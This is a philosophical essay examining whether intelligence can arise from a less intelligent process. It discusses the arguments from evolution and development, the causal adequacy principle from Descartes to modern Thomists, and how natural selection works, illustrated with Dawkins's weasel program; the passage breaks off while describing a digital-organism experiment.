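# Can intelligence come from a less intelligent process? The arguments from evolution and biological development

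## The question, the two arguments and their terms

Can a process with little or no intelligence produce something more intelligent than itself? Philosophers argued over versions of this question long before the theory of evolution, mostly in disputes about whether the order of the world is evidence of a designing mind. The case for answering yes now rests largely on two facts of biology. The first is that natural selection produced people, who can plan, without any planning. Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable differences affect how many offspring survive. The second is that every person develops from a fertilised egg, a single cell that cannot think.

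### The two arguments

The argument from evolution runs as follows.

1. Natural selection is less intelligent than human beings are.
2. Natural selection produced human beings, along with their intelligence.
3. Therefore a less intelligent process can produce greater intelligence.

The argument from development has the same shape, but its subject is the growth of one individual.

1. A fertilised egg is less intelligent than the adult it grows into.
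2. The adult, along with the adult's intelligence, arises from the egg.
3. Therefore greater intelligence can arise from less.

Both arguments are valid, almost trivially, since anything that has happened is possible. Any dispute has to be about the premises or what their terms mean.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses evolution in a more ambitious argument. His premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if it did, people can produce artificial intelligence before long. He concludes that there will be artificial intelligence unless something such as a disaster or a lack of will prevents it. He reasons that evolution needed no "antecedent intelligence or forethought", so creatures who have both should be able to produce intelligence much faster. He also considers the objections that evolution may have had help from a superintelligent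 being or from processes that are not mechanical, or may have had an enormous amount of luck. To answer them, he suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim that evolution produced human-level intelligence.

The argument from evolution should include the same addition, because someone who believes evolution was guided can accept that it produced us and still deny that a less intelligent process did. The possibility that evolution was lucky is a problem for Chalmers's forecast, since engineers cannot count on being lucky, but not for the argument from evolution, which claims only that a less intelligent process can produce intelligence, even if by luck.

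David Hume's eighteenth-century *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* contains an early form of the argument from development. One speaker, Cleanthes, holds that the world resembles a machine and so must have a designer. The sceptic Philo answers that the world looks at least as much like an animal or a plant, which comes from "generation", meaning reproduction and growth. He adds that experience better supports putting generation before reason, since we see reason arise from generation every day and never see the reverse. A third speaker, Demea, asks how order can spring from anything "which perceives not that order which it bestows". His question assumes something close to the adequacy principle, the claim that a cause must have at least as much of a perfection, such as intelligence, as its effect has. Philo replies that a tree passes its organisation on to its seedlings without knowing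 about it. He says that insisting all such order ultimately comes from design begs the question.

But Philo's case has a gap. Children who grow up to reason have parents who already reason, so Demea could say that intelligence passed from adult to adult through an egg. To close the gap, Philo has to go back to earlier ancestors. The writer Kevin Kelly notes on his blog, The Technium, that every living creature descends through an unbroken series of ancestors from a first cell some four billion years ago. Far enough back in that line, the ancestors could not reason, so Philo needs the argument from evolution to explain how their descendants came to do so.

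### Genes, brains and bits

A parent passes mainly DNA to a child through the egg or sperm. DNA is a long molecule with two strands, each a sequence of four kinds of chemical base, written as A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a C with a G, so each strand determines the other and biologists measure the length of DNA in base pairs. A gene, in the traditional sense, is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a particular protein or set of proteins. The genome is the whole DNA sequence an organism inherits. The US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that people have 20,000 to 25,000 genes, and the Talking Glossary of Genetic Terms gives the length of the human genome as about 3.1 billion bases.

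A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence, such as a copying error when a cell divides. Most mutations are not inherited, because only those in eggs and sperm can pass to offspring, according to NHGRI's *Mutation*. These are the source of the new heritable differences that natural selection acts on.

Neurons are the nerve cells that carry signals in the brain, and a synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. A fertilised egg has no neurons, while the human brain is usually said to have 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify this figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

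A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, such as the two sides of a fair coin. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, by the engineer Claude Shannon (1948), credits the word to his colleague J. W. Tukey. A letter of DNA has four alternatives. If all four are equally likely, two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the letter. The first could be "Is it A or C?", and the second separates the remaining pair. So one letter carries two bits. Three letters in a row have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible spellings and carry six bits. In general, choosing among N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits. Shannon chose the logarithm partly because it fits the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much as one. The number of bits doesn't depend on whether the letters make sense or are useful, so three letters drawn at random also carry six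 bits.

### Intelligence as a matter of degree

The two arguments compare the intelligence of evolution, a cell and a person, which are too different to measure on a scale made for schoolchildren. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew out the common features of definitions proposed by psychologists and others, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition implies learning and adaptation without naming them, since an agent that cannot learn will fail in most unfamiliar environments. In this report, intelligence therefore means the ability to reach goals in many different and unfamiliar situations.

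The idea has a mathematical version. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one scale that could hold humans, dogs, flies and machines, and they gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward is bounded, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Simple environments count for more, and every extra bit of program length halves the weight. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test. It does show what a graded notion looks like. There is no threshold at which intelligence begins, only higher and lower scores.

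Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, says that no definition has wide agreement and doubts that definitions should be judged by whether they are "right". He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that when we replace a loose everyday word with an exact one, we should ask how well the replacement serves its purpose. Zoologists made such a replacement when they narrowed "fish" to exclude whales. Chen prefers a definition based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. An adult scores higher than a fertilised egg on this definition too.

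A harder doubt is whether intelligence is a single property that can be compared across processes. Chalmers admits that his argument assumes it is, then shows that the argument can use a specific capacity instead, such as the ability to write programs. The arguments from evolution and development can likewise use the ability to prove theorems. Neither natural selection nor an egg has ever proved a theorem, yet both helped produce every mathematician. This version is less general, because its conclusion covers only theorem-proving.

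The two arguments are about intelligence, not consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that intelligence is about what a system can do, while a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a small program that solves calculus problems better than most people, but to which few would attribute any experience. The program is so narrow that it would score low on the definition of intelligence used here, but it still illustrates the difference. In living things the two properties seem to go together, though *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns that part of this correlation may be circular, because we judge which animals are conscious partly by how clever they are. Seth allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary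 for some forms of intelligence. If so, whatever produced those forms also produced consciousness, but the two arguments would need no change. Someone who thinks that natural selection explains what people can do, but not why it feels like anything to do it, can accept both arguments.

### What "less intelligent" can mean

Many writers think natural selection has no intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, for example, refer to "blind evolutionary processes" in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). But an article on the World Economic Forum's site, *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), suggests that evolution may have started off blind but has become smarter with a couple of billion years of experience. Some biologists also credit single cells with a modest intelligence.

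If the dissenters are right, the premises above still hold, because they require only that the process be less intelligent than human beings, even if it has some intelligence. But they then support only the weaker conclusion that intelligence can increase, which leaves open whether it can begin where there was none. Showing that it can would require a stage with no intelligence at all, and anyone who grants a little intelligence to cells will have to look for that stage in the chemistry that came before them.

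A system can also succeed without understanding, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls competence without comprehension. If intelligence is defined by performance, a lack of understanding does not by itself make a system unintelligent. Legg and Hutter discuss the philosopher Ned Block's example of a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They answer that they do not care how an agent gets its results. In their view, an agent that succeeds across a huge range of environments is intelligent, and understanding matters only as far as it affects performance.

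This is a bigger problem for the argument from evolution than its supporters usually notice. The fact that natural selection understands nothing does not show that it is less intelligent than people, because a process could lack all understanding and still score high. The premise that natural selection is less intelligent needs evidence about how widely and how quickly it copes with something new. Counting survivors would not provide that evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that if intelligence were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

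### What "produce" can mean

Something can cause an effect without supplying everything that goes into it. When a match starts a forest fire, we say the match caused the fire, although nearly all the heat came from the wood.

The egg is only one cause of the adult, who also needs a womb, food, and years of talk and teaching. NHGRI's *Genome* defines the genome as containing "all the information needed for an individual to develop and function", which is reasonable as shorthand, but no genome contains the vocabulary of a language such as Portuguese. So the claim that the adult arises from the egg is true only if it means that the egg is a cause, not the sole source. An opponent could therefore object that the adult's additional intelligence may have come from parents and teachers, who were already intelligent.

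The argument from evolution holds up better if we consider everything that contributed to human intelligence. Natural selection relied on things it did not provide, including sunlight, climate, predators and a steady stream of mutations. But unless something superhuman intervened, none of these had human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent contributors were our ancestors themselves, at whatever level they had reached by then.

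Chalmers mentions evolution as a case in which less intelligent systems create more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and selection, but he calls it indirect and reserves the word "creation" for something more immediate. Someone might similarly want to reserve "produce" for direct making. That would change the wording of the premise but not the dependence of human intelligence on the process.

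### Possible, understood, likely

People who accept the arguments often add that intelligence must be fairly easy to produce, since a blind process produced it. This requires the further premise that if evolution produced human intelligence, then it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to do so. Shulman and Bostrom state this premise in their version of the case for machine intelligence, which the Alignment Forum's entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reproduces. The problem with the premise is a selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only observers who exist can collect it. Even if intelligence had evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had evolved.

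We can also know that something happens without knowing how. Hume's Philo says that reason and generation are names for powers "whose effects are known, but whose essence is incomprehensible", but he thinks he can still argue from the effects. He is surely right about that much. Long before anyone had seen a human egg, people knew that infants grow into adults who reason.

If their premises hold, the two arguments support only the claim that greater intelligence can come from less. This claim is more modest than the other two, but it would be enough to refute the adequacy principle. That principle is a universal claim about causes, so one counterexample refutes it, even if the case is rare and we understand little about how it came about.

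## The principle that a cause cannot give what it lacks

If the adequacy principle is true, each of the two arguments must have a false premise, however strong the biological evidence seems. Defenders of the principle think that anyone who denies it must believe that something can come from nothing, so they do not regard it as a generalisation from experience that a single counterexample could overturn.

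Suppose an effect has more of some good quality than its cause had. The extra cannot have come from the cause, which had no more to give, so it must have come from nothing, which is absurd. Everyday life seems to support this. Nobody can hand over fifty pounds they don't have, and a cold stove will not warm a room.

### Descartes's version

René Descartes relied on this reasoning in the third of his *Meditations* (1641), where he tries to prove that God exists. He has already set aside everything he can doubt, including the physical world, but he still has his ideas, and he asks where his idea of an infinite and supremely intelligent being came from. He takes it as evident that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing has at least as much reality as the thing itself, and infers that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect. (An efficient cause brings a thing about, as a builder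 does a house.) He then extends the rule to ideas, so that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as what the idea represents. He concludes that a finite mind could not have invented the idea of an infinite being, so an infinite being must have put it there.

The proof has few defenders today, but the rule about causes does not depend on it. Descartes also applies the rule to his own origin. He argues that because he thinks, whatever ultimately made him must think too, even if his parents or other causes came in between. If he is right, natural selection could not have produced human minds without help.

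The rule would be absurd if every cause had to resemble its effect. Descartes avoids this with a distinction he took from the scholastics, the philosophers of the medieval universities. A cause has a quality "formally" if it simply has it, and "eminently" if it has something higher. The online *Lecture Supplement on Descartes* quotes the scholar Jean-Marie Beyssade's example of giving three coins to a beggar. A poor man with three coins in his purse has them formally, while a banker with a large account has them eminently. According to a note on Early Modern Texts, a site of modernised philosophical classics, to have intelligence eminently is to have it in some higher form without being straightforwardly intelligent. So natural selection would need to have something better than human intelligence to satisfy the rule, not just be very different from a mind.

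Thomas Hobbes, one of the first readers to send Descartes objections, asked whether reality comes in degrees, so that one thing can be more of a thing than another. Descartes answered that a substance (something that exists in its own right) is more of a thing than a mode (a way for a substance to be, such as a shape or a thought), and that an infinite substance is more of a thing than a finite one.

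This answer makes the rule much less useful against evolution than it first appears. Descartes counts both himself and a stone as finite substances, which puts them on the same level. A clever person and a dull one are on the same level too. So the ranking doesn't rule out dull parents having a clever child, or even a stone producing a thinker. To conclude that thinkers come only from thinkers, Descartes has to assume that the rule holds for thought in particular, which the ranking doesn't justify.

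Pierre Gassendi, a priest who wanted to revive ancient atomism, raised a different objection, which Descartes answered in *Objections V and Replies*. Gassendi thought the maxim that an effect contains nothing that was not in its cause was true only of material causes. A builder gives a house its reality without having that reality in himself, because he takes it from elsewhere and passes it on. He also thought the word "eminently" was empty, arguing that to say a cause had a quality in a higher form is only to say that it lacked the quality and could produce it.

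Descartes replied that Gassendi had things the wrong way round, because it makes no sense for a perfection of form to exist beforehand in the material. Jonathan Bennett, who prepared the English text, illustrates this with a silver coin, whose inscription came from the die that stamped it and can't be explained by studying silver. This is a fair reply to Gassendi, but the example favours Descartes because the die already carries the pattern in reverse. Wind blowing over flat sand produces evenly spaced ripples, though neither the wind nor the sand had ripples beforehand.

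Another of Descartes's replies helps his opponents. Gassendi had claimed that even our invented ideas come from outside us, because we build them from things we have sensed. Descartes answered that, by this argument, the sculptor Praxiteles never made a statue, since the marble did not come from within him. A chimera is a chimera because of how someone has put the goat and the lion together. So rearranging old parts can produce a new form. Descartes believed that rearranging them required a mind, but that claim is about who can arrange things and needs its own argument.

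Descartes would also have rejected the argument from development. When Gassendi said that the mind grows and weakens with the body, Descartes agreed that it works less well in an infant, but compared it to a craftsman with a faulty tool. A craftsman's skill does not come from the condition of his tools. On this view, the mind is there from the start and thinks even in the womb, and development only gives it a better instrument, so no egg ever becomes a thinker. But a craftsman who lacks only a good tool can use his skill as soon as he gets one, while a child whose brain has matured still has to learn arithmetic.

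### Locke on unthinking matter

In book IV, chapter x, of *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke argued for a version of the principle that doesn't rely on degrees of reality. He reasoned that something must have always existed, because otherwise there would be nothing now. There are now beings that know things, so either some knowing being has always existed, or there was once a time when nothing knew anything. In the second case, knowledge could never have begun, because it would have had to come from things that had none.

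Locke argues that unthinking matter could not by itself be the origin of thought. A pebble at rest cannot set itself moving, and even if matter had always been in motion, that motion would not amount to thought. Grinding matter into finer particles does not help, since small particles push and resist one another just as large ones do. Rearranging the particles changes their relative positions, and Locke could not see how that would give them knowledge.

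His argument concerns how there could be any intelligence at all, which is where the argument from evolution is most vulnerable. An account of how apes became people does not explain that.

But the argument rests mostly on what Locke could not conceive, and he was inconsistent about how much that proves. Earlier in the same book of the *Essay*, he says we understand too little about matter to rule out that God could give a suitably arranged body the power to think. It is hard to see how we could know too little to rule that out, yet enough to rule out matter thinking without God's help. Locke also overlooked what particles can do besides push and resist. Atoms bond into molecules, and some molecules, such as DNA, serve as patterns for copies of themselves.

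### Whether a whole can do what no part can

Locke's remark about position was at the centre of a long public debate from 1706 to 1708 between Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and ally of Isaac Newton, and Locke's friend Anthony Collins. Clarke had already argued, in *A Demonstration of the Being and Attributes of God* (1705), that an effect cannot have a perfection its cause lacked, because that perfection would then have no cause. Against Collins he made a similar argument about wholes and parts. He held that a body is a collection of separate particles, and that any real quality of the whole must be the sum of qualities of the same kind in the parts, as the size of a wall is the sum of the sizes of its bricks. He concluded that a collection of particles cannot be conscious if none of the particles is.

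Collins answered that the particles of a rose can together produce the sensation of its scent, although no single particle can, and that a ball is round although its parts are not. Clarke replied that the scent is a quality of the person who smells the rose, not of the rose, and that a ball's roundness consists of the smaller curves of its pieces, which are the same kind of quality as the whole ball's roundness. Consciousness, he said, really does belong to the thinker, and is not a sum of anything like shape or motion.

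Clarke's reply has some force if the subject is consciousness, and philosophers still argue about whether conscious experience could depend only on how parts are arranged. But intelligence, in the sense of an ability to reach goals, is different, because wholes can have abilities that their parts lack. A watch can keep time and an arch can span a river, though no single wheel or stone can. Clarke could rightly say that a watch's timekeeping is just its wheels moving one another, but reaching a goal may likewise be just many small parts acting on one another. He would need a separate reason to think otherwise.

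If a whole can have abilities that its parts lack, then a cause that produces the whole only has to bring the parts together in the right way, and does not have to supply the abilities separately. For example, a landslide that contained no bridge may leave a slab of rock across a stream, and people can then use the slab as a bridge.

### What only experience can show

The claim that any extra perfection must have come from nothing assumes that a cause produces its effect by passing on something it already has. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argues that we don't know this, because nothing we find in a cause lets us predict its effect before we have seen it act. We learn what causes what by seeing one kind of event regularly follow another. As far as we can tell by reasoning alone, "Any thing may produce any thing", and he includes reason among his examples. Hume says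 that we see no connection between any cause and its effect, so failing to see one between motion and thought is no reason to deny that motion can produce thought. He adds that experience shows that changes in the body change what we think.

Many philosophers believe there is more to causation than Hume allowed, but they can still accept his more modest point that we cannot work out by reflection alone which causes can produce a given effect. For example, nobody could have known without observation that hydrogen, which burns, and oxygen, which feeds fire, combine to form water, which puts fires out.

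In Part VII of the *Dialogues*, Hume has Philo turn this point against the design argument. Philo says that if the world resembles a living thing, perhaps it grew. A comet might be the seed of a world, which ripens as it passes from sun to sun and then sprouts in the chaos outside. Or it might be an egg, like the one an ostrich leaves to hatch in the sand. Demea calls these suppositions wild and asks what data Philo has for them. Philo agrees that "we have no data to establish any system of cosmogony". He offers the comet theories only to show Cleanthes that reason is just one of at least four sources of order in our small corner of the world, along with instinct, generation and vegetation. He thinks we favour reason because our own minds use it, and suggests that spiders with a planet of their own would find it obvious that the universe came out of a belly.

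Demea then argues that if the world could sow the seeds of new worlds, that would be one more sign of design, because so wonderful a power could hardly come from anything else. William Paley argued similarly in *Natural Theology* (1802), where he imagined finding a watch that produced other watches and said it should only increase our admiration for the watchmaker.

Philo answers that Demea can prove his claim only by showing, without appealing to experience, that order is by its nature inseparable from thought and that matter cannot have order of itself. Philo also reminds the others that when he asked what caused the divine mind, Cleanthes replied that explanations have to stop somewhere and that it is enough if experience supports each step taken. By that standard, Philo may stop at generation. If Cleanthes insists on looking for a designer behind generation, Philo may look for a birth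 behind the designer, as the Greek poet Hesiod did with his families of gods. Philo thinks generation is the better stopping place because experience supports it.

Cleanthes admits that he cannot answer on the spot. He says that common sense is against Philo, whose "whimsies" may puzzle people but will never convince them. This response has some value, since it can be sensible to distrust a clever argument before finding the mistake in it. But anyone can respond the same way to the adequacy principle, which is also supported by clever reasoning and conflicts with the ordinary observation that babies who cannot reason grow into people who can.

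Demea's claim also doesn't support the principle as much as he needs. Even if God designed the first seeds, an acorn would still grow into an oak without knowing anything about oaks. Demea has only moved the intelligence from the acorn to God. To keep the principle, he would have to apply it to all of an effect's causes taken together, not to each cause separately.

### The total cause

Thomists, the followers of Thomas Aquinas, defend the principle today under the name "principle of proportionate causality". Edward Feser, in *Aristotle's Revenge* (2019), derives it from Aristotle's account of change. An ice cube is actually solid and potentially liquid, and when it melts, its potential to be liquid becomes actual. Merely potential heat cannot melt it, because what is merely potential cannot do anything. So whenever a potential becomes actual, something already actual must be responsible.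 Feser concludes that whatever is in an effect must "in some way preexist in the total cause", because otherwise some part of the effect would have become actual with nothing actual to make it so.

Feser considers the objection that someone can get a black eye from a person who does not have one. He answers that having a feature outright is only one of several ways a cause can contain what is in its effect. He also denies that evolution is a counterexample, because biologists explain evolutionary changes by mutations, changes in the environment, selection pressures and other earlier factors, and never treat them as if they arose from nowhere.

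Feser adds that both sides in the dispute over the mind rely on the principle. Materialists argue that the mind has no immaterial aspect, because a purely material process could not have produced one. Many dualists argue that it does have one, so something besides matter must have been involved. Both sides do assume that an immaterial mind could not come from matter alone, but some philosophers reject that assumption. They think that matter arranged in certain ways gives rise to conscious experience by a basic law of nature.

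Other Thomists have found evolution harder to accommodate. Carl (2020), in *Thomas Aquinas on the Proportionate Causes of Living Species*, notes that people often cite the principle as a reason to worry that Aquinas's metaphysics cannot be reconciled with evolution. Aquinas held that the animals he called perfect need a parent of the same species. If so, the first member of such a species could not have come from ordinary reproduction.

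One way to reconcile evolution with this principle is to count God among the causes. Tabaczek's *What Do God and Creatures Really Do in an Evolutionary Change?* uses the idea of an instrumental cause, which can achieve something beyond its own power when a higher cause uses it, as a pen can write a poem in a poet's hand. If God works through natural selection, the causes of human minds together include more than enough intelligence. But Thomists believe that God works through every natural event, including rain and friction, so this would not distinguish evolution from other natural processes. Among natural causes, the less intelligent would still have given rise to the more intelligent.

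If the total cause doesn't include God, much depends on what "in some way" means. Some scholastics allowed that a cause could have a quality "virtually", meaning that it has the power to produce that quality. In *A Thomistic argument for the Principle of Proportional Causality*, Pruss (2025) credits his student Colin Causey with observing that this makes the principle trivial, since every cause has the power to produce what it produces. Gassendi had made nearly the same complaint about "eminently". Feser's reply about evolution seems to need this trivial reading, because mutations and selection pressures do not have human intelligence or anything higher. They contained it beforehand only in the sense that together they could produce it.

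### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the principle is that whatever produces a quality must have at least as much of it. The weak form is that everything that contributed to an effect must together have been enough to produce it. Defenders of the principle tend to argue for the weak form and then use the strong one.

Heat from friction refutes the strong form. Two cold hands become warm when someone rubs them together. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that he had boiled water without fire by having horses turn a blunt borer against the metal of a cannon for two and a half hours. A defender of the strong form might say that the warmth was already there as energy. This is partly right, because energy is conserved and the water gained no more of it than the horses put in. But physicists had to discover that by measurement, and hotness is not conserved. Neither is knowledge, since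 a teacher who explains long division to thirty children knows it just as well afterwards. The strong form seems obvious as long as we think of causes as giving away money, which leaves the giver with less.

A pupil who surpasses her teacher is closer to evolution. Suppose a chess coach trains a girl who eventually beats him, and then beats everyone else. The coach did not have the skill he helped to produce. Defenders will reasonably say that he was only one of the causes, along with her talent, the games she studied and thousands of hours of practice. But none of the people who contributed, including the girl herself a few years earlier, played as well as she does now. The causes were enough to produce the skill, though none of them had it. So saying that the quality must be somewhere in the total cause would not rescue the strong form, unless "being in" the cause only means that the cause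 can produce it.

Neither case refutes the weak form, which is also compatible with evolution. Evolution satisfies it if mutation, selection and the rest of natural history were enough to produce human minds, and we would have to learn from biology whether they were.

Pruss accepts that the principle has obvious apparent counterexamples, such as a mathematical genius whose parents are both bad at mathematics. He is still reluctant to reject it, because it seems more puzzling how something conscious could come from something that is not, or how something that represents the world could come from something that represents nothing. He suggests that the unproblematic cases involve a difference of degree and the puzzling ones a difference in kind, but he admits that this distinction is not sharp enough, since nearly everyone agrees that dogs can come from wolves.

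If intelligence is a matter of degree, most of its evolution belongs with the cases that raise no difficulty. Representation is harder to set aside, because a creature that reaches goals in unfamiliar situations probably has to represent those situations somehow. Pruss says that the most plausible way to deal with such a puzzle is to show how the seemingly more perfect thing reduces to something of the same sort as its cause. For an ability, at least, that would mean finding simple parts that lack the ability and showing how they produce it together.

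Pruss also sketches a new argument for the principle. He counts one good quality as a higher perfection than another if understanding the first makes it possible to understand the second, but not the other way round. He assumes, with Aquinas, that by understanding a cause we understand its effect, and that to understand a thing we need only understand the goods it has. Suppose that a cause produces some good G. Let H be all the goods of the cause taken together, which he assumes is itself a good. Whoever understands H understands the cause, and so understands G. H is therefore at the same level as G or higher, and the cause has G formally or eminently.

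Pruss says that the assumptions depend on large and controversial parts of Aquinas's system. But even if we grant all of them, the adequacy principle does not conflict with evolution. On these assumptions, someone who fully understood four billion years of mutations, environments, births and deaths would understand human intelligence, and most biologists would agree. That history would then have a perfection at least as high as human intelligence, although the history itself is not intelligent. The principle would conflict with evolution only if "higher" meant "more intelligent", which it does not mean in this argument.

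Pruss also mentions a version of the principle restricted to "irreducible" perfections, those that nobody could understand as a combination of lower ones. This version might be both plausible and incompatible with an unguided evolution of minds, provided that intelligence is irreducible. But to know that it is, we would first have to know that no account of intelligence in terms of simpler abilities can succeed, and the two sides disagree about that. Philo had asked Demea for the same kind of proof.

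Later critics have kept returning to the strong form. Robert MacKenzie complained in the 1860s that Darwin had put ignorance in the place of wisdom, and some recent writers make the claim in terms of a measurable quantity, saying that no process can produce more information than it started with. Others grant that matter in the right arrangement could think, but say that such an arrangement is far too improbable to arise without a mind to plan it. They have replaced the adequacy principle with a claim about probability, and judging that claim requires knowing what natural selection can do.

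## How natural selection works without foresight

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*, explains natural selection with the taipan, a highly venomous snake. If taipans differ in how toxic their venom is, and the more venomous ones survive and reproduce better, taipans will evolve more toxic venom. This can happen without any snake wanting it or anyone planning it. The process needs only variation, inheritance, unequal reproduction and repetition.

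### The mechanism

Mutations supply the variation. Some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, but biologists call mutations random because a mutation is no more likely to happen when it would benefit the organism. Joshua and Esther Lederberg tested this in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants* (1952). They grew bacteria on a plate, pressed velvet onto it, and used the velvet to stamp the same pattern of bacteria onto several plates containing an antibiotic. The few resistant colonies tended to grow in the same places on each plate, so the bacteria there must have been resistant before they were exposed to the antibiotic. The Lederbergs confirmed this by breeding resistant bacteria from the matching places on the original plate, which had never contained antibiotic.

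Inheritance makes the differences last across generations. A taipan whose venom is stronger because of its genes can pass the advantage to its offspring, but one whose venom is stronger because it has eaten well cannot.

Even a slight difference in reproduction can change a whole population. Suppose one snake in a thousand carries a gene, and carriers leave 101 offspring for every 100 that other snakes leave. If we ignore the complications of sexual reproduction, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent each generation, like savings earning interest. After about 1,400 generations, all but one snake in a thousand will be carriers. Luck matters more when a mutation is new, because its only carrier may die young for unrelated reasons. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading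 through a large population. Useful mutations therefore usually disappear, and selection depends on a steady supply of new ones.

Selection can build complicated things only because it is repeated. Once most snakes carry one improvement, the next mutation will probably happen in a snake that already has it. In this process, called cumulative selection, each round starts from the survivors of the last. According to Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, this makes such a difference because useful arrangements of parts are rare but tend to resemble one another. Random changes to a working clock are therefore much more likely to produce another working clock than random assemblies of gears are. Miconi adds that this is a reasonable assumption about many kinds of system, not a logical necessity.

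None of these steps depends on what will be useful in the future. A mutation that is harmful now will usually die out, even if it would have been very useful a thousand generations later.

### MacKenzie's complaint

Robert MacKenzie understood in 1868 that natural selection works without foresight, and he thought this refuted the theory. He wrote that Darwin had made "Absolute Ignorance" the maker of living things, and that the theory amounted to saying that the maker of a perfect machine need not know how to make one. He called this a strange inversion of reasoning, since everyone knew that fine machines came from people who understood them, and living things were finer than any machine.

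Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, says that MacKenzie described exactly what Darwin discovered. Before Darwin, people thought that lesser things came from greater ones, with God at the top. Darwin replaced this "trickle-down" theory of creation with a "bubble-up" one, in which the simplest things that can copy themselves come first and minds come late.

Copying, mutation and unequal survival produce adaptations, and a lack of knowledge doesn't prevent this. MacKenzie's summary is unfair in one respect, because it suggests that ignorance itself produces them, when a rock also has no knowledge and produces nothing.

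Dennett compares Darwin's idea with one of Alan Turing's. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job, and many of the people who did it had degrees in mathematics. Turing realised that they didn't need to know what arithmetic was. A machine that followed simple enough rules about symbols could have competence without comprehension, getting every sum right while understanding nothing.

Many living things behave in useful ways without knowing why. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, which leaves more food for the cuckoo, but the chick doesn't know this is the reason. The larva of the caddis fly makes a sieve that catches food from running water, much like a lobster trap in design. People who make lobster traps can usually explain the design, but Dennett says the reasons for the sieve's design are not represented anywhere, either in the larva or in the process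 that shaped it. They are reasons only in the sense that larvae with better sieves ate better and left more young.

This explains how a process without understanding can produce competent creatures, but people also understand things. Dennett thinks that understanding is built from competences. In an interview for Big Think, he says that we send children to university to gain comprehension because we think competence comes from it, and that we have this backwards. He notes that cells contain trillions of proteins that move, proofread, cut and join things, and that none of these proteins is alive or understands anything. He asks why comprehension should be the only exception if the other abilities of living things are composed of such parts.

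That is a good question to put to Clarke, who held that a whole could not think if its parts did not, but it doesn't explain how the change happened. In *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, Clatterbuck (2018) points out a case where such an explanation is missing. Some animals learn only by trial and error. Others, on Dennett's view, can first try out an action in their heads, using a model of the world that they need not understand. Clatterbuck asks what chooses between the imagined outcomes if the animal neither acts on them nor understands them. She also finds no suggestion in Dennett's book of how the second kind of animal evolved from the first. The choice might also be automatic, with the reactions that make an animal avoid real pain also making it avoid actions that its model links to pain, but this is only a guess.

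### From monkeys at typewriters to digital organisms

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known demonstration of cumulative selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He imagined a monkey typing at random on a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar, with a line from *Hamlet* as the target: METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, and there are 27²⁸ (about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰) possible strings of that length, so specifying one takes about 133 bits. A computer typing ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

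Dawkins then wrote a program that used selection. It started with a random string and made many copies, with occasional errors. It picked the copy that most resembled the line from *Hamlet*, even if the resemblance was slight, and copied that one in the next generation. In three runs it reached the whole line in 43, 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour.

A simpler version shows why keeping partial successes takes so many fewer attempts. Suppose we change one randomly chosen character at a time to a different random character, and keep the change only if it corrects an error. If *k* of the 28 characters are wrong, the chance of choosing a wrong one is *k*/28, and the chance of replacing it with the right one is 1/26. So the next correction takes 728/*k* attempts on average. A random string usually has about 27 wrong characters, and adding up the attempts from *k* =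 27 down to *k* = 1 gives roughly 2,800. We can add them because each correction is kept. If all 28 characters had to be right at once, we would have to multiply instead, and the average would be 27²⁸ attempts.

The program therefore refutes the common argument that something as complex as an eye could not have arisen by chance because a random arrangement of its parts would almost never work. That low probability applies only to single-step chance, and biologists do not think eyes arose that way.

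Dawkins's program is a poor model of evolution, as he said himself. It compares each string with a distant target, while natural selection has no target and depends only on which organisms survive and reproduce now. Critics say that the target gives the program the answer in advance, which matters for the question of where the information in a genome comes from. The program also has a less often noticed problem. It counts every correct letter as an improvement, although a string with five correct letters is no more useful as English than one with four. Selection could not build whole organs if half-built ones were equally useless, and we cannot learn from the program whether they are.

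*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much it matters that intermediate stages are useful. Its digital organisms were short computer programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for processing time. The ancestor needed 15 of its 50 instructions to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Each population held 3,600 organisms and ran for nearly 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

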